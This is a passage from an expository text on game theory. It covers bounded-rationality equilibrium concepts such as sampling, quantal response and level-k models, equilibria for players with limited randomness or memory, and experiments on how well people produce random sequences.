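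People who learn this way can keep making choices that no belief would justify. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people each own two books. Each person values their own books at 1 apiece and the other's at 3, and decides how many to give away without any promise of a return. Giving nothing is always best. But a newcomer who happens to try giving books when the other person is generous, and keeping them when the other isn't, may conclude that giving is better. In one equilibrium, 28 per cent of people give away one book and 20 per cent give away both.

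Trying each action more times before choosing can also leave all players worse off. Suppose two players each choose between a greedy action and a modest one. If the opponent is greedy, both actions give a payoff of 0. If the opponent is modest, the greedy action gives 2 and the modest one gives 1. When players try each action once, about 59 per cent of them are greedy, and the average payoff is about 0.66. As the number of trials grows, the share of greedy players approaches 100 per cent and the average payoff approaches 0.

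### Best responses to a small sample

Selten and Chmura describe a different kind of sampling, in which players know their own payoffs. In an action-sampling equilibrium, each player observes seven past choices by people in the other role and plays a best response to that sample, tossing a coin if two actions are equally good.

In the 320 game, Top is the better action whenever Left makes up more than one eighth of Column's choices. A single Left among seven observations is one seventh, which is enough. Row therefore plays Bottom only after seeing no Left at all:

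p = 1 − (1 − q)^7.

Column plays Left after seeing at most three Tops among seven. Both conditions hold when Row plays Top about 68 per cent of the time and Column plays Left about 15 per cent of the time. Each player responds optimally to their sample, and all the randomness comes from sampling. Even if Column played the Nash mixture, Row would see at least one Left in 61 per cent of samples, so sampling makes Row more likely to choose the action with the rare large prize.

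The same arithmetic makes the predictions jump as the prize changes. With a prize just below 280 cents, Row needs to see two Lefts before Top looks better, and the equilibrium is about 61 per cent Top and 27 per cent Left. With a prize just above 280, one Left is enough, and the equilibrium is the one given above. We would not expect real people to change their behaviour so abruptly over a few cents, although the jumps would be smoother in a population whose members took samples of different sizes.

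The plausible kind of sampling depends on what players know. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games*, a 2021 paper, treats action sampling as plausible for people who know the payoffs but not how often their opponents choose each action, and payoff sampling as plausible for people who don't know the payoffs or can't see what their opponents did. Tennis players would fall in the first group, and drivers choosing between roads in the second.

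Sampling also gives a simple account of some situations that are hard to analyse using Nash equilibrium. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes an election with a left, a centre and a right candidate. Voters on the left and right rank the centre candidate second. Each voter asks two people how they intend to vote. A left-wing voter who hears one "centre" and one "right" treats the race as being between those two and votes for the centre. Otherwise the voter chooses the left. Right-wing voters follow the same rule with left and right swapped, and centrists always vote for the centre. If 40 per cent of the electorate is left-wing, 20 per cent centrist and 40 per cent right-wing, then in equilibrium about 24 per cent of left-wing and right-wing voters switch to the centre. The centre candidate wins with 39 per cent of the vote against about 30 per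 cent for each rival, despite having the smallest base. In standard models of strategic voting, by contrast, voters work out the tiny probability that their own vote will be decisive.

### Beliefs that are good enough

Goeree and Louis recall a behavioural economist's quip about quantal response equilibrium: "I like the Q and the R but not the E." They object that people who make mistakes when choosing between two actions are unlikely to have solved the equations above. They illustrate this with a game in which each player has an action that is better whatever the other does:

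| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Down | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

Fully rational players would choose Down for Row and Right for Column, whatever they believed about each other. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 1, Row plays Up 24 per cent of the time because Row correctly believes that Column plays Left 7.5 per cent of the time. Any other belief would change Row's probabilities. So in this game, logit equilibrium requires players to have accurate beliefs about each other, even though it is meant to model imperfect players, while full rationality does not.

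The objection assumes that players deduce their beliefs. Selten and Chmura note that players could instead estimate each action's expected payoff by averaging its past payoffs, which requires no knowledge of the opponent. This is a good answer for people who have played a game many times, but not for Goeree and Holt's subjects, who played the 320 game once.

Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium relaxes both assumptions of Nash equilibrium, that players choose their best action and that their beliefs about each other are correct. Players need only choose actions with higher expected payoffs, given their beliefs, more often than actions with lower ones. Their beliefs can be wrong, as long as the errors don't change how the actions rank by expected payoff.

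These conditions are enough to solve the 320 game without any parameter. Suppose Row plays Bottom more often than Top. Then Left pays Column more than Right, so Column must play Left more than half the time. But Top pays Row more whenever Left has a probability above one eighth, so Row should be playing Top more often, which is a contradiction. Row must therefore play Top at least half the time. Column then plays Left at most half the time, and Left must have a probability of at least one eighth for Top to be the better action. The prediction is every combination in which

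- Top has a probability between 1/2 and 1
- Left has a probability between 1/8 and 1/2

The Nash equilibrium is one corner of this rectangle, and both players mixing 50-50 is another. The choices of Goeree and Holt's subjects, 96 per cent Top and 16 per cent Left, are inside it. The beliefs can vary even more widely. A Row player who expects Left 90 per cent of the time is badly mistaken, but the belief is good enough because Top is still the better action.

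M equilibrium predicts a set because it only requires players to rank their actions correctly, and they could do that while choosing them in many proportions. A set is harder to refute than a point, and this one covers 3/16 of all possible combinations. Goeree and Louis proved that the choices in any one M equilibrium cover at most 1/4 of the possibilities when two players have two actions each, and at most 1/36 when they have three each. However, a game may have several M equilibria, and the theory doesn't specify which one will occur.

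In two other concepts, players choose best responses to mistaken beliefs about others. In cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced in 2005, players correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on others' private information. A bidder in an auction, for example, may not realise that winning means everyone else thought the prize was worth less. In Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium, also from 2005, players group different situations together and expect others to behave in each one as they do on average across the group.

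### A few steps of reasoning

All these models describe equilibria or steady states, in which behaviour and beliefs are consistent in some way. Level-k models do not require this consistency. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed them in 1994 and 1995, and Rosemarie Nagel did so in 1995 using a guessing game. In this game, a large group of people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because players who expected a positive average would want to guess below it.

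A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player believes everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player believes everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22, a level-3 player guesses 15, and so on. Every player above level 0 plays a best response to the belief that all the others reason exactly one step less, but that belief is wrong.

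Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong changed this last assumption in 2004. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a level-k player believes the others are spread across levels 0 to k − 1. The true shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so the share at level k is e^(−τ)τᵏ/k!, and each player knows the relative sizes of the levels below their own. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. They expect an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33⅓ = 40, so they guess 27 instead of 22. A level-3 player guesses 24. No player at any higher level guesses below 22, because the deepest thinkers know that most people don't think deeply. Their beliefs are almost correct and they come close to winning, while a player who chose the Nash equilibrium number would lose.

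Level-k reasoning also makes sense of the traveler's dilemma, where the equilibrium claim of 180 doesn't depend on the size of the penalty for naming the higher number. Goeree and Holt ran the game with penalties of 5 cents and 180 cents. A level-1 player assumes the other player names a number from 180 to 300 at random, so raising a claim from n to n + 1 changes the level-1 player's expected payoff in proportion to 300 − n − 2R, where R is the penalty. With a penalty of 5, this is positive below n = 290 and zero at 290, so a level-1 player names 290 or 291, a level-2 player names 289 and a level-3 player names 288. With a penalty of 180, raising the claim always lowers the expected payoff, so a level-1 player names 180.

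Level-k players have wrong beliefs, so the result would surprise them if they saw it. A level-1 player in the guessing game who learned that the average had been 30 would have no reason to guess 33 again. Level-k models therefore suit games that people play for the first time or only once. Sampling equilibrium describes populations with a history of play. Quantal response equilibrium is limited to much the same settings by the argument that players can estimate payoffs from experience. Supporters of these models can give different accounts of the 320 game without contradicting each other if they have different kinds of player in mind.

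### Free parameters

Nash equilibrium has no parameters to adjust, but a theorist using these models must choose a precision, a sample size or the share of players at each level. Selten, who developed action-sampling equilibrium, and Chmura originally chose a sample of seven because of George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of short-term memory. They call this a weak reason, and only later found that seven fitted better than other sizes. They could find no theoretical reason for choosing a particular precision in quantal response equilibrium.

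A parameter that changes from game to game can't predict behaviour in a new game, so Selten and Chmura treated λ as a constant of human behaviour and used a single value for all twelve of their games. This is reasonable, but λ has to change whenever the currency does, and one unit of payoff may not mean the same thing to players in different experiments.

Level-k models are even more flexible. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) gives an example in which two players each choose A or B. If they match, both get nothing. Otherwise, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. Level-1 players choose A, and level-2 players choose B, so a theorist can explain any frequency of A by assuming that the same share of players are at level 1 and the rest at level 2. If levels instead follow a Poisson distribution, the frequency of A must lie between 1/2 and 5/8 whatever the value of τ.

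The same freedom would let a theorist fit the 320 game after the event. At levels 1 and 2, Row plays Top. A level-1 Column is indifferent and picks at random, and a level-2 Column plays Right. If a third of people are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, Row always plays Top and Column plays Left one time in six, which is close to what Goeree and Holt's subjects did. This match would be stronger evidence for the model if the shares had been fixed in advance.

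Quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any game if the theorist is free to choose the errors, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Its defenders reply by restricting it to "regular" responses, under which every action has some chance of being chosen, probabilities change smoothly, raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. Goeree and Louis found that the choices compatible with any regular quantal response equilibrium are exactly those in an M equilibrium, so in the 320 game they fill exactly the rectangle above. In some games the restriction allows only one prediction. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) has a game with three actions per player in which every regular equilibrium gives each action a probability of one third.

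Regular responses can also be too restrictive. In a symmetric game that Goeree and García-Pola ran, each player chose R, B or Y, with these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Y | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Subjects chose B 88 per cent of the time, which no regular quantal response equilibrium allows. If B is the most common choice, Y pays more than R, so in such an equilibrium players must choose Y more often than R. But whenever Y is more common than R, Y also pays more than B, so B can't be the most common choice. The subjects' stated beliefs averaged 25 per cent R, 52 per cent B and 23 per cent Y, and given those beliefs B was the best action. Quantal response equilibrium fails here because it assumes that beliefs are correct. M equilibrium fails too, since it allows the same choices as regular quantal response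 equilibrium. Goeree and García-Pola's concept, S equilibrium, requires only that the action that is best given players' beliefs is also best given their actual choices.

### Unexplained noise

Rubinstein calls a model bad if its agents violate rationality and the modeller specifies no reasoning procedure that explains the violation. Logit choice seems open to this criticism because its formula describes how often people err but not why. Osborne and Rubinstein add that such rules seem to require payoffs to mean more than what the players prefer, since the size of a payoff difference also determines how likely a mistake is.

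One reply is that the noise may be private information, as in purification, so nobody is being irrational. Another is that a theory can usefully describe errors before anyone understands their cause, much as an engineer can use a measured coefficient of friction. Neither reply explains how the errors should change when the game changes, and the logit formula can get this wrong. If Row is given a second, identical button for Top, the game is the same in substance, and a Nash equilibrium gives the two buttons together the same probability as before. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 1, the chance that Row plays Top rises from 84 to 90 per cent, because the formula treats the second button as a separate option with its own error. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) traces the problem, which the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960, to the assumption that errors are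 independent across actions, and proposes an equilibrium that allows other kinds of error. That removes the anomaly but requires the theorist to make more choices about the errors.

Sampling equilibrium meets Rubinstein's standard better. Selten and Chmura stress that its noise comes from inside the model, because the sample size and the payoffs determine it completely. Duplicating an action still matters when players sample payoffs, but the reason is easy to understand, since the duplicated action gets two chances to do well by luck. The procedure can be hard to believe, though. Osborne and Rubinstein applied their version to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. In the only Nash equilibrium, the first player stops at once, although both would do better if they went on for a while. In an S(1) equilibrium of a long enough game, the first player almost never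 stops at once. Osborne and Rubinstein warn that this makes sense only if neither player understands the structure of the game.

### Where the reasoning starts

Every prediction of a level-k model depends on what level-0 players do, which the modeller decides. If the naive guess in the guessing game were 75 instead of 50, level-1 players would guess 50 and level-2 players 33, so a guess of 33 would show two steps of reasoning instead of one. In abstract games, modellers usually assume that level-0 players choose at random. In other games, one action may stand out, and two careful modellers could make different assumptions about level 0.

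In some games, the modeller's assumption about where reasoning starts matters less. In the 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Rubinstein designed in 2012, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 tokens. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. A player who doesn't think about the opponent would naturally ask for 20. The best response to that is 19, which is also the best response to an opponent who chooses at random, so the choice between these two starting points makes no difference at any higher level. The game is therefore good for measuring how far people reason, but it doesn't show where reasoning starts in an auction or a price war.

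The level-k model is also fragile because it assigns a single belief to each level. Goeree and García-Pola tested two games for which the model makes identical predictions. Subjects' average beliefs were about the same in both games, but their choices differed substantially. In one game, the level-1 action was the best response to a much wider range of beliefs, while in the other, a small error in beliefs was enough to make a different action better.

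Level-k models also assume that people who reason only a few steps choose perfectly given their beliefs. Kim and Kim (2022), in *Probability Matching and Strategic Decision Making*, tested this by having 106 participants bet several times on events with known probabilities, such as one with a three-in-four chance. The best plan is to back the likelier event every time, but about a quarter of participants split their bets roughly in proportion to the probabilities. When the same people played the 11–20 game eight times without feedback, those who had split their bets also varied their requests more, though their average level of reasoning was no different. A modeller who assumes perfect choice would interpret this variation as differences in depth of reasoning.

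The obvious fix is to combine limited reasoning with noisy choice. In Goeree and Holt's "noisy introspection" (2004), players think about what others think, with more error at each further layer. Brian Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) built a family of models in which players choose with different levels of precision and may misjudge one another's. Standard quantal response equilibrium is the special case in which everyone has the same precision and knows it. The cognitive hierarchy model is a limit of the case in which players believe that all the others are less precise than themselves.

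## Equilibrium when players have little randomness to draw on

In the models of noisy choice, players are unpredictable whether they want to be or not. Another group of theories assumes that players choose well but find it hard to be unpredictable. These theories keep best responses and correct beliefs, but assume that randomizing lowers a player's payoff or that players have a limited supply of randomness.

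### When randomising has a cost

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) models players who choose a computer program to play for them and whose payoffs are reduced for the resources it uses. In its rock-paper-scissors example, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Using a program that always plays the same action reduces a player's payoff by 1, and using one that randomises reduces it by 2.

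This game has no Nash equilibrium. If player 1 randomises, at least one of the actions in the mixture does as well as the mixture itself, because the mixture's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of its actions. By always playing that action, player 1 would earn at least as much from the game and save 1 in costs. So player 1 cannot randomise in equilibrium, and by the same argument neither can player 2. But if both play fixed actions, at least one of them isn't winning and would do better by switching to the action that beats the other's.

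The argument works for any extra cost of randomising, however small. But if that cost is a small c, two players who both mix evenly are still in an approximate equilibrium, because each could gain only c by switching to a fixed action.

Halpern and Pass reached a similar result without penalizing randomness. In their version, players are penalized only for computation beyond the first 10,000 steps. A fixed number of fair coin tosses can't produce a probability of exactly one third, because T tosses have 2^T equally likely results and 2^T is not divisible by 3. A player can toss twice, assign three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and start again after the fourth, but this procedure has no upper limit on its length. A player who plays rock if still undecided after 10,000 steps chooses the three moves with almost equal probability, so again only the exact equilibrium disappears.

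Under mild conditions, an equilibrium does exist if players can randomise without penalty. Harsanyi's purification also avoids the problem, because small private differences in payoffs can make players unpredictable without randomising.

### Counting coin tosses

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, gave players a fixed stock of random bits, where one bit is the result of one toss of a fair coin. The players repeat matching pennies for n rounds, and the loser pays the winner 1 each time. In the only Nash equilibrium both toss a coin in every round, which takes n bits each. With fewer bits no exact equilibrium exists, and the shortfall determines how close the players can come:

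*For any γ between 0 and 1, there is an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than γ per round by switching, if and only if each player has at least (1 − γ)n bits.*

A player with only two coin tosses for three rounds can become predictable. The player might toss for rounds 1 and 2, then play heads in round 3 if the first two choices differed and tails if they matched. Any one or two of these rounds look like fair tosses, but an opponent who knows the rule can predict round 3 from the first two and win it for certain.

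In general, a player with b random bits has at most 2^b possible sequences of play. The opponent can list them all, bet in each round on the action that most of the remaining sequences prescribe, and cross off the sequences that turn out to be wrong. If nearly all the remaining sequences agree, the opponent will probably win the round. If they are evenly split, the opponent wins only half the time but crosses off half the list.

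Budinich and Fortnow combined these effects by tracking the opponent's winnings minus the base-2 logarithm of the length of the list. When a share p of the list prescribes the more common action, the opponent expects to win 2p − 1, and the logarithm falls on average by p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)). These add up to at least 1 for any p from one half to 1, so the combined quantity, which starts at −b, grows by at least 1 a round on average. The logarithm is never negative, so after n rounds the opponent is ahead by at least n − b on average. Over 100 rounds, a player with 90 random bits can expect to lose at least 55.

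In a game that repeats forever, players who care less about later rounds need only a finite number of random bits. If each round matters 1 per cent less than the one before, 459 bits are enough to keep the total a player could gain by switching strategies below the stake of a single round.

The opponent's method takes an enormous amount of computation, because a player with 90 random bits has about a billion billion billion possible sequences. A player can therefore get by with much less randomness against an opponent with limited computing power, provided that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Much of cryptography depends on these functions, although nobody has proved that they exist. With one, a player could stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no opponent limited to polynomial time could predict noticeably better than chance.

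For players with this limit, Budinich and Fortnow proved that, for large n, there are very close approximate equilibria using only √n random bits, or any smaller power of n, if and only if one-way functions exist. Under a further assumption, a player who can compute for longer than the opponent needs only on the order of log n random bits.

### Opposed and shared interests

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the first of these results to all two-player zero-sum games. If a player needs at least β bits to play any equilibrium of the game once, the player needs at least nβ bits to play any equilibrium of the n-round game. In a zero-sum game, the worst punishment a player can face is being held to the equilibrium payoff, so the threat of future punishment can't deter a player from exploiting an opponent who plays predictably in some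 round.

When players share some interests, one coin toss each can be enough for a match of any length. In one of Hubáček and colleagues' examples, both players get 3 if they cooperate and average 0 if they play matching pennies. A player who plays heads or tails against a cooperator gets 6, and the cooperator gets −3. Each player also has a punishing action that holds the other to −3 at best. In one equilibrium, both cooperate until the last round, when each tosses a coin to choose heads or tails. A player who deviates gains 3 once but is then punished for the rest of the game, and so loses at least 3 even if only the last round is left.

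### Entropy and biased coins

A stock of fair coins is a crude description of somebody whose choices are partly predictable. The standard measure of unpredictability is entropy. If the possible results of a random choice have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Lopsided mixtures need less randomness than even ones. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2 = 0.81 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. In the equilibrium of the 320 game, Column plays Left one time in eight, which takes 0.54 bits per round.

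Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, study a player with limited entropy who faces an opponent with no limits. They measure a strategy by its strategic entropy, the most entropy its play can have against any opponent, and suggest viewing this as the cost of randomising.

In one of their examples, Row gets 2 if the actions match and 0 if they don't, so Row can guarantee an average of 1 by mixing evenly. With only 0.81 bits of randomness per round, Row could play a 75–25 mixture every time, but the opponent would always avoid Row's more likely action and Row would average 2 × ¼ = 0.5. Row does better to mix evenly in 81 per cent of the rounds and play a fixed, predictable action in the rest, which guarantees an average of 0.81. The 75–25 mixture does worse because it uses 81 per cent as much randomness as a fair coin but guarantees only half as much.

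The general result uses a function U(h), the most a player can guarantee in one round using a mixed strategy with entropy at most h. Neyman and Okada proved that in the long run the player can guarantee cav U(h), where cav U is the smallest concave function that is never below U. In the example, cav U is the straight line from 0 to 1.

In *How to play with a biased coin?*, Gossner and Vieille (2002) instead studied a player who privately sees one toss of a biased coin in each round and has no other source of randomness. The long-run guarantee is again cav U(h), where h is the entropy of the coin. To achieve it, the player has to save up tosses. Valizadeh and Gohari (2019) explain in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* that the player divides the game into long blocks and uses the tosses from each block to generate the actions for the next. A thousand tosses of the 75–25 coin can supply about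 811 nearly fair choices.

Extracting that much randomness takes skill. Von Neumann's way to get a fair result from a biased coin is to toss it twice, count heads-tails as heads and tails-heads as tails, and ignore the other results. With the 75–25 coin, this gives only about 19 fair choices per 100 tosses. A player who relied on this method would average 0.19 in Neyman and Okada's example, less than the 0.5 from playing whatever the biased coin shows.

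A player's actions can also affect how much randomness is available later. In *The controlled biased coin problem* (Gossner and Tomala, 2005), the coin's bias depends on what the player does, so the player may do better by choosing an action that has a lower immediate payoff but makes them harder to predict later. Valizadeh and Gohari let the opponent see a noisy version of the player's tosses. This matters when players randomise by looking at something the opponent can also see, such as a clock.

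### Limited memory

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the opponent's action determines which state comes next. In 1985 Neyman modelled players who can use only automata of limited size, and in 1986 Rubinstein modelled players who care about both their payoff and the number of states in their automaton.

Limiting a player's memory also limits their randomness. Players can choose an automaton at random before the game, but with two actions per player, there are at most (2m²)^m automata with m states. A random choice among ten-state automata therefore provides at most about 76 bits of randomness. By Neyman and Okada's theorem, in a 1,000-round version of their example, a player who randomizes this way can't guarantee an average payoff above 0.08, while a player with unlimited randomness can guarantee 1.

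In the prisoner's dilemma, limited memory can help both players. If players without limits repeat the game a fixed number of times, they defect in every round in any Nash equilibrium. Halpern and Pass consider tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires counting the rounds. If counting lowers a player's payoff by more than the last defection would add, it is an equilibrium for both to play tit for tat. A reduction of 0.011 is enough with Halpern and Pass's payoffs, in which each round of cooperation pays 3, over 50 rounds with a discount of 10 per cent per round. They suggest testing the idea by showing players how many rounds remain to see whether their behaviour changes.

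### Mixing over a short list

In a large game, an equilibrium mixture may involve thousands of actions in awkward proportions. In *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003) proved that much simpler mixtures are nearly as good in a game where two players have n actions each and payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

*For any Nash equilibrium, any ε > 0 and any whole number k ≥ 12 ln n/ε², there is an approximate equilibrium in which each player picks at random from a list of k actions, repeats allowed. Neither player can gain more than ε by switching, and both payoffs are within ε of those in the Nash equilibrium.*

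They proved this by drawing the k actions in each list at random from the player's equilibrium mixture. Each of Row's actions should then earn about as much against Column's list as against Column's full mixture, because the average of many independent draws is usually close to the expected value. The chance that a particular action earns at least ε/2 too much is at most e^(−kε²/2). There are only 2n actions to check, so when k is large enough, the chances of all the possible failures add up to less than 1, and at least one pair of lists must have no failures.

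If ε is 0.1 and each player has a million actions, a list of about 16,600 is enough. With a thousand actions the formula gives about 8,300, which is more than the number of actions, so the theorem is useful only for very large games. *Simple approximate equilibria in large games* extends the idea to games with many players, where the number of actions each player needs grows only with the logarithms of the number of players and the number of actions.

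A short list gives the player less to remember, but it doesn't save much randomness. Choosing from 16,600 actions takes about 14 random bits each time, compared with about 20 for choosing evenly from a million.

### How much predictability an opponent can use

Most of these theorems assume that the opponent knows the player's strategy but not the results of the random draws. A human opponent has to find the pattern first. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, an opponent who can predict a choice with probability p gains 2p − 1 per round, so a player who switches actions 60 per cent of the time can lose 0.2 per round. This player's choices have an entropy of 0.97 bits per round, and Budinich and Fortnow's result implies that a player with that much randomness need lose only about 0.03. The player who over-alternates loses more because every round is slightly predictable, when it would be better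 to be completely predictable in a few rounds and random in the rest.

A pattern like this takes many rounds to detect. Over N rounds, the switching rate of a truly random player has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√N. A rate of 60 per cent is therefore two standard deviations from the expected 50 per cent after about 100 rounds, a rate of 55 per cent after 400, and a rate of 51 per cent after 10,000. Opponents will often miss small biases in a single match.

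However, the opponent can act on a weak suspicion. If the player really is mixing evenly, this doesn't lower the opponent's expected payoff unless the player notices and responds. An opponent who already knows that people tend to over-alternate can start exploiting that tendency in the second round.

Looking for patterns also takes effort. In Halpern and Pass's model of tennis, the server may lose concentration by trying to randomise well, and the receiver by trying to predict the serve. If the receiver's possible advantage from predicting is worth less than the effort, there is an equilibrium in which the server randomises imperfectly and the receiver doesn't try to predict. Mild patterns in serves might then be consistent with equilibrium.

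Nobody observes the costs directly, which weakens this defence. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a theorist who is free to choose the costs can make almost any behaviour an equilibrium. The explanation still suggests a test. If the cost of concentrating stays the same as the stakes rise, it should matter less, and play should become harder to predict.

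## How well people can produce random sequences

Theorems about limited randomness do not establish how much randomness a player can produce. Psychologists have tried to measure this, usually by asking people to imitate a series of coin tosses. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach predicted the result in 1949, when he wrote that people untrained in probability who tried to invent a random series would include too few runs of the same outcome.

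Wagenaar (1972), in *Sequential Response Bias*, reviewed the 15 experiments that followed. Subjects made 20 to 2,520 choices from 2 to 26 options, without feedback. Nearly all the experimenters found that people's choices depended on their earlier ones, and most found over-alternation. In the one exception, a 1955 experiment, 60 people stamped X or O on cards, apparently at random. Wagenaar suspected that the equipment had hidden the bias, since it is easier to keep using the stamp in your hand than to pick up the other one. The experiments are hard to compare because no two differed in only one respect. Comparison is still a problem today, and Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, note that researchers still use many different measures of randomness.

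### What the sequences look like

These 20 coin flips are made up, but they have the features that psychologists usually find:

H T T H T H H T T H T T T H T H H T H H

Each half of the 20-flip sequence has five heads and five tails, which would happen with a fair coin only about 6 per cent of the time. The result changes from one flip to the next 12 times out of 19, or 63 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 50 per cent for a fair coin. The longest run is three, although 77 per cent of fair-coin sequences of 20 flips have a run of at least four.

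A fair coin switches 12 or more times in 18 per cent of such sequences, so 20 flips are too few to prove anything. In longer sequences the bias is easier to see. The expected number of runs of at least k in n fair flips is (n − k + 2)/2ᵏ. The table compares this, for 100 flips, with a person who switches 60 per cent of the time:

| Length of run | Fair coin | 60 per cent switching |
|---|---|---|
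| 1 or more | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| 2 or more | 25.0 | 23.9 |
| 3 or more | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| 4 or more | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| 5 or more | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 or more | 1.5 | 0.6 |

This person produces too many runs overall, but only half as many runs of five or more as a coin does.

In *The perception of randomness* (1991), Wagenaar and Maya Bar-Hillel write that people seem to aim for "local representativeness", meaning that even a short stretch of the sequence should contain the right proportions and look irregular. Short stretches of real coin flips often lack both properties.

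### Why people switch too often

One explanation is that people have a mistaken idea of chance. If so, they should make the same mistake when they judge sequences that someone else has produced. In 1972 Wagenaar found only four experiments on this, two for and two against, but later evidence mostly supports the explanation. According to *The role of the working memory storage component*, people in several experiments judged sequences that switched 60 to 70 per cent of the time to be more random than sequences that switched half the time. In *Making Sense of Randomness*, Falk and Konold (1997) argue that people judge randomness by how hard a sequence is to encode. They link this to the mathematical theory of complexity, in which a sequence is more random if the shortest program that can reproduce it is longer.

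The mistaken idea may be what psychologists call the law of small numbers, the belief that a small sample should closely resemble its source. Suppose someone thinks that every block of four flips should include two heads. The possible blocks are HHTT, HTHT, HTTH and the same three with heads and tails swapped. These have one, three and two switches, an average of two in three chances, or 67 per cent. If the person balances every block of six flips instead, the rate within each block is 60 per cent. So a person who balances heads and tails over four to six flips will switch about as often as people think a random sequence should.

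Other explanations involve limits on memory or attention. George Tune argued in 1964 that people can't keep count of all the combinations they have used. Alan Baddeley objected that a system with no memory would never produce dependencies between choices. Another view is that people struggle because they have to keep ignoring what they have just done.

Memory and a mistaken idea of chance can also jointly affect the sequences people produce. In Yaakov Kareev's *Not That Bad After All* (1992), 398 people from three age groups did coin-tossing tasks. Kareev argued that people try to produce a typical sequence within the span of short-term memory, and that frequent switching between heads and tails is a by-product. Memory would then set the length of the stretch in which they try to balance heads and tails.

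People are noisier than they should be in many tasks, yet too predictable when they try to be random. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, argue that both come from the way the mind samples possibilities, by moving from one to another nearby instead of starting afresh each time. In two experiments, people showed the same biases when they had to imitate uneven distributions or ones they had only just learned. If this theory is right, an observant opponent could predict some of a player's errors, whereas quantal response equilibrium is usually applied as if those errors were independent from one round to the next.

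### Randomness with something to win

Critics have complained that these tasks are artificial. Subjects usually had no incentive to do well and no feedback on their performance, and Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, add that some instructions biased subjects towards particular errors. Far more people need to avoid being predicted than ever need to imitate a coin.

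In 1992 Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu had pairs of people play a zero-sum game with two actions, in which players benefit from being unpredictable without anyone telling them to be random. Their players came noticeably closer to random choice than people who produced sequences without an opponent. But when Budescu and Rapoport (1994) compared games with and without a second player in *Subjective randomization in one‐and two‐person games*, they found similar departures from randomness in both, although players seemed to think differently in each.

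Playing for points can also introduce new patterns, because people tend to repeat an action that has just won and drop one that has just lost. Sundvall and Dyson had 40 people play rock-paper-scissors against a computer that chose at random, in blocks of 90 rounds. As a group, the players showed no significant tendency to repeat or switch after a win, a loss or a draw. But only 9 of the 40 in one block and 11 in another had no detectable habits. Much of the group's apparent randomness therefore came from different people's habits cancelling out, which wouldn't hide one person's habits from an opponent. The computer never punished predictable play, however, so the players had little reason to correct it.

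In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation*, Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021) asked 153 undergraduates to produce 200 random choices of rock, paper or scissors, then play 200 rounds against a computer, then produce another 200 random choices. The students had half a second for each choice. In the two main groups, the computer searched for patterns in a player's past choices and results and used them to predict and beat the next move. One of these groups was told about this and that they had to be as random as possible to win.

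Wong and colleagues measured the randomness of players' sequences by compressing them. Their program replaces repeated strings with shorter codes, so a patterned sequence shrinks more than a random one. They divided each sequence's compressed length by the average compressed length of 1,000 computer-generated sequences, so a score near 1 means that the player's sequence was about as random as the computer's by this measure. Ninety-five per cent of computer-generated sequences of the same length scored between 0.973 and 1.027.

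Both groups' average scores were inside this range during the game but outside it before and after. The warning about the computer's method made no detectable difference. Players kept one improvement, as their runs were still longer after the game than before it, but their compression scores fell back.

This is weaker evidence of random play than it sounds. The range describes single sequences, and the average score of 50 random sequences would almost always be within half a percentage point of 1, so a group could pass this test while being clearly less random than a computer. Wong and colleagues had also dropped 12 people with extreme scores. More tellingly, only 7 of the 99 players beat the computer. Each player started with 100 points and won or lost a point in every round that wasn't a tie. A random player would have finished with about 100 on average, but the uninformed group averaged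 76 and the informed group 79.

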